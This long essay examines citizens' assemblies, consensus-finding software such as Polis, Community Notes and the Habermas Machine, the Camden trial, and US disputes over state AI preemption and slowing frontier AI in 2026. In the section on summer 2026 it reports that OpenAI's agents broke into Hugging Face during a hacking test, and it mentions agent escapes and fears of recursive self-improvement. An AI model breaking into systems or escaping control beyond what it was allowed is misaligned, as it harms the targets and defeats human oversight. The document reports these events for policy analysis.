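The campaign group Citizens' Track on AI has the less ambitious aim of making local assemblies and global citizen deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and organisations in India, Uganda and Latin America. It launched a white paper around the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 and sent recommendations for the next Dialogue at the end of that month. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

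Citizens would have little to influence at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance because it can't make rules. They might achieve more by suggesting questions to the UN's scientific panel on AI, such as whether AI should spread at all.

A neighbourhood group that uses a local toolkit and recruits whoever is interested will consist of people who already follow the issue, so its conclusions may look more representative than they are.

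### Giving an assembly some authority

Most assemblies' recommendations are not legally binding, and defenders of elected government think this is right. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. An assembly can be very good at the first two, but its members go home afterwards and voters cannot remove them. Giving an assembly binding power would therefore move a decision from unaccountable executives to residents who are also unaccountable.

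Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years and choose three "constitutions", the documents that set out which values an AI model should follow. Companies could ignore the council's choices, but the federal government would buy only models that comply with one of the three, which would give the council real influence over frontier models.

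Frazier's design puts power over the agenda partly outside the council, which may select constitutions but not draft them. Candidate constitutions would come from AI companies, research organisations and anyone with 100,000 signatures, while experts in government and industry would compile the training materials. If every candidate constitution accepted the same debatable premise, the council could not remove it. A company could also submit several versions that differ only on points it does not care about.

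Sponsors do visible damage when they promise more than they deliver. France's climate convention had 150 members chosen by lot, and President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". The government then weakened or dropped many of them, and in February 2021 the members gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Because an assembly's recommendations are public, people can at least compare them with the law and easily see what was refused.

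### People who were not in the room

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that assembly members change their minds because they have learned something, and so no longer think like the population they were chosen to mirror. Everyone else is then expected to accept conclusions they haven't reached themselves, which Lafont calls blind deference. The objection applies with some force to Snohomish County, where 29 of more than 870,000 residents heard the evidence.

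Before some referendums in Oregon, an assembly of about two dozen voters chosen by lot spent several days studying a ballot measure. They wrote a page of findings and arguments for and against it, which the state posted to every household. In a study by John Gastil and colleagues of a 2010 measure on longer prison sentences, voters assigned to read the page were far less likely to support the measure than voters who did not read it. The page gave people outside the assembly reasons they could judge for themselves, and because it came by post, it reached them regardless of which newspapers they read.

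Evidence is mixed on whether people who don't take part in citizens' assemblies trust them. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2023) surveyed people in 15 western European countries and found that assemblies appealed most to those with less education, little confidence in their own political competence and a low opinion of elites, groups that other forms of consultation tend to miss. But support also depended on whether respondents expected an assembly to recommend what they wanted. That is worrying because an assembly's legitimacy depends on whether people who dislike its recommendations still accept them.

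In an experiment with about 3,000 Belgians, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) described political decisions made with and without a citizens' assembly. Involving an assembly raised support for the political system if the government adopted its recommendations, but lowered it if the government rejected them. By that finding, Snohomish's council would have been better off not asking for recommendations than asking and failing to act on them. Respondents judged a short description of an imaginary case, so people who followed a real one might react differently, particularly if the government explained its refusal.

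### Ireland's referendums

Ireland has the longest record of linking deliberation by randomly selected citizens to binding referendums. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair considered same-sex marriage in 2013, and 79% of members supported it. In a 2015 referendum, 62% of voters approved it. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended much wider access to abortion, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban.

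The referendums address several objections at once. Voters had the power to make binding decisions, which assembly members lacked. The campaigns gave everyone outside the assembly weeks to hear the arguments, including those against its view, so nobody had to defer to it blindly. Politicians had also avoided both subjects for years, and the assemblies gave them a reason to act.

The Irish record is less impressive beyond those two votes. The convention also recommended letting 16-year-olds vote, but the government never called that referendum. An assembly on gender equality reported in 2021, and the government then wrote its own, weaker wording for a constitutional clause on care. Voters rejected the government's wording by almost three to one in March 2024. They had not voted on the assembly's text, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would have accepted it, but it does show how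 much control remains with whoever drafts the question.

The United States has no national referendums, and no country can put a company's training plans to a vote as easily as a constitutional clause. But about half the American states let citizens place measures on the ballot. In a state vote on who pays AI auditors, voters could receive a one-page statement from a citizens' assembly, as Oregon voters have on other measures. The vote would also be an obvious target for the rival super PAC networks, whose advertisements would reach voters far more often than a mailed statement.

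## Software that looks for agreement across groups

A citizens' assembly can hear only a few dozen people. Some software is designed to include thousands by replacing most of the talking with calculation. It collects short opinions or ratings and searches them for positions that people on different sides accept. Most of these systems use bridging, which ranks statements by how well opposed groups receive them instead of by total support. The details of the calculation determine who can block a statement.

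### Polis

Polis is an open-source program that governments in Taiwan, Finland and the Netherlands have used for consultations. A participant sees one statement at a time, of at most 140 characters, and clicks agree, disagree or pass. Participants can't reply to a statement, but they can submit new ones for others to vote on. The software places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into groups. For each group, it estimates the probability that a random member agrees with a given statement:

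(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added numbers give a statement with no votes an estimate of 50% and keep the first vote from moving it to 0% or 100%. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that even one small group united against a statement can keep this product low.

Suppose 100 participants vote much like the security engineer and ten vote much like the illustrator, and everyone votes on two statements.

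| | Agree, group of 100 | Agree, group of 10 | Total support | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 80 | 2 | 75% | 81/102 × 3/12 = 0.20 |
| Statement B | 60 | 6 | 60% | 61/102 × 7/12 = 0.35 |

An opinion poll would rank A first, but Polis ranks B higher because most of the small group rejects A. This protects the illustrators from being outvoted on the use of their own drawings. It would equally protect ten employees of an AI company who voted alike to block a statement about audits.

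Other bridging formulas rank different statements highest. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares Polis with Remesh, a commercial platform that scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. In one example, 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of them approve a statement. Remesh scores the statement highest if 60% of each group approves, while Polis scores it highest if 30 people from each group approve, which is everyone in the small group but only 43% of the large one. Polis can therefore rank a statement highly even though most of the largest group does not support it.

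Like the 80% threshold in Snohomish County, both formulas favour statements that are hard to oppose. If 95 of the engineers and nine of the illustrators agreed that "AI should be safe", Polis would give it a score of 0.78, more than twice that of statement B. Polis also reports the statements that divide the groups most, which may be more useful to someone drafting a law.

### How the groups and statements come about

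A Polis score depends on how the software groups people. Suppose it split the 100 engineers into two groups of 50. In each group, 40 people agree with statement A, but all 50 people in one group agree with B and only ten in the other do. A would then score 0.16 and B 0.12, so their ranking would reverse even though no one changed their vote.

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examines 119 Polis conversations with millions of votes. Polis can report only two to five groups, and it reported two in about three-quarters of the conversations. It starts each calculation from the result of the last one, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes without this history, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new groups are more correct, but the comparison makes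 it hard to treat a two-group result as evidence that the public falls into two camps.

Polis also favors statements that people agree with when it randomly picks which one to show next. If two statements separate the groups equally well and each has ten votes, one with only agreements is 121 times as likely to be picked as one with only disagreements. A bug removed this preference between March 2025 and July 2026, giving every statement the same chance. More people agreed than disagreed with 82% of the statements that had at least ten votes. The way Polis picks statements may have contributed to that, though participants may also have written statements they expected others to like.

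The organisers, whom Gelauff calls conveners, wrote a median of 23 statements before opening a conversation. They rejected about 45% of participants' statements, although a few very large conversations raise this figure. Polis does not tell participants whether a convener accepted or rejected their statement. The median participant spent about four minutes voting in a first session, and about nine in ten participants never came back. Conveners can collect opinions from thousands of people this way, but hardly any participants will spend long enough to reconsider an opinion.

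Blair and colleagues propose scoring each statement across many divisions of the participants instead of just one. Their method takes every other statement in turn, divides people into those who approve of it and those who don't, and averages the original statement's score across these divisions. In tests on data from Polis and a French presidential election, the method's scores changed less than Polis's when votes were missing. This makes the ranking more stable, though a vague statement could still rank first.

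### Community Notes

Community Notes lets volunteers on X write short corrections or additional context to appear beneath a post. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The software predicts each rating with an equation, which *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) sets out:

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ measures how favourable ratings tend to be overall, and iᵤ measures how generous the rater is. The terms fᵤ and fₙ describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, iₙ, measures how helpful the note is after accounting for the other terms, and X displays a note only if iₙ is high enough. The software chooses the values that best fit past ratings, so people who often disagree about notes end up with opposite values of fᵤ. It uses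 no information about anyone's politics.

An invented example shows why praise from one side isn't enough. It counts "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, leaves out μ and iᵤ, and gives each rater a viewpoint of +1 or −1. If both sides find a note helpful, the equation fits with iₙ = 1 and fₙ = 0. If the +1 side finds it helpful and the −1 side rejects it, the best fit is iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0.5. If the −1 side hasn't rated it, many combinations of iₙ and fₙ fit equally well. X's published code penalises a large iₙ five times as heavily as a large fₙ, so iₙ would be only about 0.17, with viewpoint accounting for most of the praise.

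X (then Twitter) used a simple majority of ratings until 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares English-language notes from the eight months before the change with those from the seven months after it, and concludes that the change reduced polarization. Russia's invasion of Ukraine four days before the change complicates the comparison because it changed what people posted about.

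The bridging rule also assumes that one division matters most. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X gives each person and note a single viewpoint number to avoid reading patterns into too little data. In the United States, that number will probably reflect the left-right divide, but arguments about AI often divide people in other ways. Left- and right-leaning raters might all approve a note that dismisses warnings about AI agents, while the engineers who study those agents reject it. If there are only a few engineers, the equation would treat their objections as noise.

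Earlier research covers notes on all subjects. Isaac Slaughter, Axel Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated that a note reduced later reposts of a misleading post by 46%, but total reposts by only about 12%, because most sharing happened before the note appeared. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes people had written had never appeared on X. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 displayed notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% entirely accurate, but claims about vaccines are easier to check against settled research than claims about what an unreleased AI model can do.

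*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) describes a two-stage method that predicted the following week's ratings with a median error 28% lower than that of X's approach. But predicting more accurately what raters will accept does not show whether a note is true. An accurate note on a divisive subject can stay hidden indefinitely because one side won't approve it.

A displayed note is close to a focal point because everyone who opens the post sees the same text under it. But X shares an owner with the developer of the Grok models, so the platform has a direct interest in the subject of any note about AI. Unlike most newspapers, X lets outsiders check for interference by publishing the code and ratings behind the notes.

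### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which writes compromises instead of searching for them. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. As *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains, a language model then drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32. A second model reads each member's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the drafts. The software uses these predicted rankings to run a simulated election and shows the group the winner or several leading drafts. Members criticise the preferred statement in writing, and the machine drafts and ranks revised versions.

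One way to count the rankings is the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs. Suppose two of five members rank three drafts A, B, C, two others rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. Only one person puts B first, but three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C, so B wins. The method tends to find compromises like this, but if a majority agrees on a first choice, that draft wins, and a small group cannot block it as it could in Polis.

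In the original trial, published in *Science* as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), 5,734 participants discussed British political questions in small groups for about 15 minutes per question. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is a modest lead over an even 50% split. The machine had a larger advantage in speed, taking seconds where people took several minutes.

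Disagreement within the groups fell after the machine mediated but not after unmediated discussion. It is unclear how much of this fall came from other members' reasons and how much from a well-written statement, given that AI can out-persuade professional canvassers. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities more than their share. The team repeated the experiment with a representative British sample and got similar results, but this replication was not independent, because the team had built the machine. The model also dates from before 2024, so the trial provides little evidence of how a current model would perform.

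Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different worry in a letter to *Science*, which MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises. Participants may trust the machine because they think it is objective, even though people chose how to tune the models and count the rankings. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of deliberative democracy that such choices build into the system. For example, replacing the Schulze method with a rule that protects the least satisfied member could change the winning statement without anyone in the group noticing.

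The machine's name is also contentious. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus in this way. The objection is strong because Habermas thought that several considered opinions could coexist. Participants in the trial sent their opinions and criticisms to a machine, which returned a text it predicted they would like. They may have thought hard about that text, but they didn't have to answer one another. The machine doesn't supply them with evidence either, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, so an uninformed group could agree on a statement that is well written but wrong.

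### Public input on how AI should behave

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Gelauff describes the sample as representative, unlike those of most Polis conversations, which anyone with the link can join. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues published the results in 2024 as "Collective Constitutional AI". Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with support across the opinion groups into a constitution for an AI model and trained an experimental version of Claude on it. About half of the constitution's principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written itself.

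When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the model's actual constitution. Few public consultations on AI are known to have affected a product so directly. But the company chose the question, removed statements it considered unsuitable and decided afterwards which principle to adopt.

The people who develop these methods often have links to AI companies. Huang co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project and was working as a researcher at Anthropic by 2025, according to The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*. This gives Anthropic's critics a reason to want someone else to choose the opening statements next time, though it doesn't discredit the results, since the vote data are public.

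Another process, described in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), uses a language model to draft policy directly from public responses. It ranks each response by the level of agreement in whichever group agrees with it least, then turns the highest-ranked responses into policy clauses. Organisers can define the groups in advance, for instance by age or party, or derive them from voting patterns. Groups defined in advance are easier to explain to the public, but they can miss an unexpected division.

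A consultation on AI regulation by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese participation project, did more to make people respond to one another. The Polis software sorted the participants into five opinion groups and identified the most divisive statements. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) explains that the organisers then took those statements into a live discussion. As in a deliberative poll, people rated each statement before and after discussing it.

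### The Camden trial

Between September 2025 and March 2026, the British think tank Demos ran a trial with Camden council in London and several technology providers. It showed how much of a discussion is preserved when software takes over more of it. The subject was care for older and disabled adults, but a council or parliament would face the same difficulties with a consultation on chatbots. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, paid for the trial, though the organisers did not have to use Google's technology.

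Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes how the trial alternated between large and small groups. More than 1,200 residents first used Remesh to say what would matter most if they or a relative needed care. A panel of 41 residents, selected by lot from those who had volunteered to do more, then heard from experts and suggested what to do. More than 550 residents commented on a summary of the panel's work, and 30 panel members returned to write the final recommendations.

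In the first stage, 59% of participants had never taken part in a council decision before. But 67% were women and only 29% were men, although the council had made a special effort to attract men. Having many participants did not correct for the bias in who chose to respond. Remesh was supposed to find agreement in such a large group by predicting how residents would vote on statements they had not seen. The council decided not to use these predictions because the provider had left technical questions about them unanswered.

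Software worked worst when it had to replace human facilitators. The panel used PSi, an audio platform that put people in small groups, prompted those who had not spoken and carried the most popular ideas into the next round. The 41 members had to rank 71 ideas in four ten-minute rounds. Nobody could discuss the whole list, and the council judged that the exercise "lacked sufficient rigor". The council trusted an earlier PSi ranking of ten priorities more, because a larger share of the panel had considered each one.

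Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that organisers listening in found some groups silent at first. One participant thought that two others had hardly spoken because they were nervous, and several people wanted to see the faces of those they were talking to. The groups improved with practice, and between 83% and 93% of participants said they had been able to share their opinions, although people who feel able to speak may still not get an answer. The council went back to Zoom, with human facilitators, for the final sessions.

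Time explains much of the difference between the stages. The first 1,200 residents spent an average of 11 minutes each, or about 220 hours in total, while the final panel of 30 spent 12 hours each, or 360 hours in total. At the end, 83% of the panel said their perspective had changed a lot. Eleven minutes gave the larger group little time to change their views, and the council did not measure whether they did.

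*Habermolt* (2026) identifies the same limit in other systems. An AI mediator can summarise thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. The paper's solution is to let AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but a resident whose representative conceded a point without her would have no more reason to accept the result than if she had been outvoted.

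The panel's recommendations reached the council's cabinet on 6 July 2026. In Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), officials asked the cabinet to note the recommendations as a basis for future strategy. They reported that the council was already doing most of what residents had suggested, and concluded that residents needed better information about its services. They also wrote that the council still preferred to meet people in person, or combine meetings with online participation, and would look for open-source software to adapt.

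## Two disputes traced from debate to outcome

Camden's council chose the question, recruited the residents and received their report, but nobody organised the two largest American arguments about AI in that way. One, about whether states may regulate AI, began in Congress in May 2025. The other, about how fast companies should develop frontier AI, grew rapidly in July 2026. Both spread through many separate groups before officials acted.

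### A clause that threatened several groups at once

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. A clause in the roughly thousand-page bill barred states from enforcing laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, wrote on X on 3 June that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no because of it.

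Several groups were already campaigning against the clause, each to protect a different kind of law. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media wanted states to be able to regulate chatbots. Musicians in Tennessee wanted to keep the ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects a performer's voice from imitation by AI. AI safety advocates hoped that California and New York would make frontier developers publish safety plans. State officials of both parties objected to losing their power to regulate a whole technology. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress on 16 May, 260 state legislators on 3 June and 17 Republican governors on 27 June.

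These groups had no common forum or view of AI, but they could all respond to the same clause because it was short, it threatened all their laws at once, and senators were about to vote on it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the *New York Times* on 5 June that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year ban on state rules, while Steve Bannon attacked the clause on a podcast whose listeners mostly don't read the *Times*. But the state officials probably had more influence than either man, since a Republican senator can ignore an opinion piece by a technology executive more easily than a letter from a Republican governor.

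### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the moratorium argued that a company sells the same AI model in all fifty states, so the strictest state can in effect set the terms for everyone. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, compared it to a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association headed by Matt Schruers, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, 131 of which became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

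Schruers's argument is stronger where particular laws conflict. At a December 2026 panel that Keith covered, he said that some states require websites to verify users' ages, while privacy rules restrict the information websites can use to do so. A large company can pay lawyers to sort this out, but a small one may have to withdraw from a state. This is a good reason for Congress to settle specific conflicts, but it only weakly supported the 2025 clause, which would have suspended the state rules without replacing them with a national one.

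### How the Senate reached 99 to 1

Cruz tried to split the opposition. On 29 June he and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics objected that companies would use that test to challenge the exempted laws in court. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, and on 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

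Opposition to the moratorium was less widespread than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause because he was going to lose without Blackburn and had little to gain from losing on the record. Two days earlier, he had apparently thought a five-year version could pass. Hardly any senator wanted to defend the moratorium publicly by the time of the vote, but the result doesn't show that all 99 who voted to remove it believed states should regulate AI.

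### What officials tried next

Supporters of a national rule did not give up after the vote. The table draws mainly on Broadband Breakfast's timeline.

| Date | What officials did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and cut off some broadband money for states with "onerous" ones | In force, but has produced no court ruling |
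| 20 March 2026 | The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not passed one |
| 4 June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | They introduced a narrower bill in July |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal regulation already overrides conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |
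| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing certain new duties on developers | Trahan is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

Alan Butler's privacy group, EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law. Even if EPIC is right, a federal lawsuit can make a state reconsider. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to notify people. EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Polis already had doubts about the original law when he signed it. In Connecticut, CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont on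 7 May to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

Opponents had more reason to accept the June 2026 draft than the 2025 clause, because it paired a three-year freeze on state laws with new federal requirements. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page text would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats still rejected it, the Democrats within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court, according to Broadband Breakfast.

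The bill has since moved towards the opponents. The July version already protected state rules for minors and state laws that apply to everyone, not just AI developers. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte, Trahan's Republican co-author, has not endorsed her changes, so she may have to pursue the rewrite without him. CCIA now has to decide whether a federal minimum is worth having if states can still go beyond it. The opponents have not agreed on what they want instead. Doug Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states, while Butler told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally.

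### The preemption dispute and the four conditions

The 2025 debate did fairly well on media independence. Amodei has an obvious interest in AI regulation, but he signed his article and readers knew which company he ran. The rival super PACs and paid influencers came later.

Feedback between citizens and elites also worked, mostly because state officials heard complaints at home and passed them to Congress. The sponsors changed the clause in response, but they were offering a bargain. A senator could accept an exemption for singers without changing her mind about whether states regulate AI well.

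Who was included depended heavily on who was organised. Tennessee's musicians had a state law and a senator who negotiated with Cruz. Their exemption would not have helped the illustrator, because it covered voices and likenesses and her complaint is about drawings. The resident had less at stake, since a county can refuse a data centre without regulating AI.

Senators responded to the debate in July 2025, when everyone present cast a recorded vote. It is harder to judge whether Trump's executive order five months later was also a response. He gave reasons for it, chiefly the burden of complying with many different state laws, but senators had already heard that argument and voted the other way. The order did concede something to the coalition by telling officials to exempt child safety from the national law they were to propose, which addressed parents' concerns but not those of AI safety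 advocates.

### The summer of 2026

The argument about pace began with an attack and a letter. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage. In an open letter published the same month, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked Washington to support an international slowdown, according to Landemore and Tang.

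The letter led the companies' own staff to join the engineers and the people worried about extinction who were already following the agents' escapes. The illustrator, the parent and the resident had little reason to join them.

By 19 August the technology writer M. G. Siegler thought the industry was behaving like Formula 1 drivers under a yellow flag, who must slow down and not overtake, although no company had formally agreed to slow down (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). Two plans might have slowed the industry. The White House was considering whether to vet frontier models before their wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test every company's models.

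On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title echoed the employees' letter. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. He committed Anthropic to the first proposal immediately. Within hours OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise, and Musk wrote "Dario is right."

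Commentators quickly questioned what authority these men had. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slower race might benefit it. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch. Neither argument shows that Amodei was wrong, since a slowdown can benefit both a company and everyone else, but both help explain why a rival or a citizen might not trust the leading company's word.

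In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called the agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed. The most powerful was President Trump, who had rejected guardrails on AI by 14 September. Axios reported him saying that the only one it needed was a strong and smart president.

### The accord and the talks with China

Fifteen days later, on 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Trump could sign it without abandoning his position because the accord is voluntary. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), it encouraged the whole industry to adopt measures similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised. Companies and the White House had agreed on its contents without giving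 the public a draft to comment on.

The talks with China were even more closed. In late September the two governments agreed to a dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described his plans for the talks but did not say whether the incident channel was working (VOA, 2026, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

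The two sides also described the meeting differently. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent reported a promise about military decisions, while China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported Xi as saying only that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

The talks matter to the domestic debate because opponents of regulation often argue that if America slows down, China will win. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this. It puts Chinese companies about six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they could not follow so closely. They learn from American models, copy proven American methods and sometimes obtain secrets. If American companies delayed each new model by six months, Chinese companies would be delayed by six months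 too, so the gap might hardly change.

That reasoning is plausible for public releases but doesn't apply to stolen secrets, which can leak before a release. Delaying releases also would not slow the work inside American companies, as ChinaTalk's article acknowledges, and people who fear a loss of control worry most about that work. The article predicts that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

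### Many proposals in November

The debate became more urgent in November, after a report suggested that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's research. People feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that some people in AI safety gave up on legislation as too slow, and argues that this is premature. Other people made proposals, which differ in what they would limit and who would enforce the limits.

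| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California report, 18 November | Recursive self-improvement, through a cap, with emergency shutdown orders if catastrophe is imminent | The state |
| OpenAI's chief scientist, by 24 November | Progress, as measured by a statistic called perplexity | Companies that coordinate a slowdown |
| Amodei's second essay, 30 November | Use of a new model to develop its successor, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, and any further advance until a company meets safety thresholds | The federal government |
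| Bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders | Superintelligence, through a permanent ban | The federal government |

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and its perplexity on a passage of *N* words is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

where each p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If a passage has two words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed it as a means of coordinating a slowdown, and OpenAI has published the figures for its own models over time, according to thezvi, in *AI #197*. (thezvi is the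 newsletter of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If every company published it, the figure might give the debate about pace a shared reference point, like the unemployment rate in economic policy. But perplexity depends on the test text, and later training can make a model much better at using tools or breaking into computers without lowering it. Few people outside the field would know how to interpret the figure, so it would mostly serve experts.

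Amodei's critics wanted more than a slowdown. Casar replied that the country "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei had already explained that he opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes careful companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts the last of these more than he argues for it. That objection is fair, since the whole case for slowing down instead of stopping depends on this claim.

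### What the public decided and what leaders settled

Company leaders agreed on the evaluators between themselves, and Anthropic chose on its own to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Citizens could not follow the negotiations that led to the accord and the dialogue with China. Polls had shown for months that Americans wanted more regulation, and the Los Angeles Times reported in February that 58% feared the government would not go far enough. Trump and the companies surely knew this when they signed the accord. But a politician can calm the public with a voluntary promise, so the polls do little to explain the form the accord took.

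Employees had more influence than other citizens, partly because AI companies compete to hire them. In his second essay, Amodei writes that he tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. The illustrator can't put that kind of pressure on AI companies. But employees' influence is also limited. When Anthropic employees asked in November whether the company should stop training better models, Amodei rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists, according to a *New York Times* essay by Jasmine Sun that Hashim and colleagues quote.

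The public had more effect on legislators. After an election in which many voters said AI had influenced their vote, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI failures quickly and brief Congress on them. Hakeem Jeffries, who will probably become Speaker in January, had left open the possibility of a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some future committee leaders are lobbying against it because it would take subjects away from their own committees. In California, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January on the report's recommendations.

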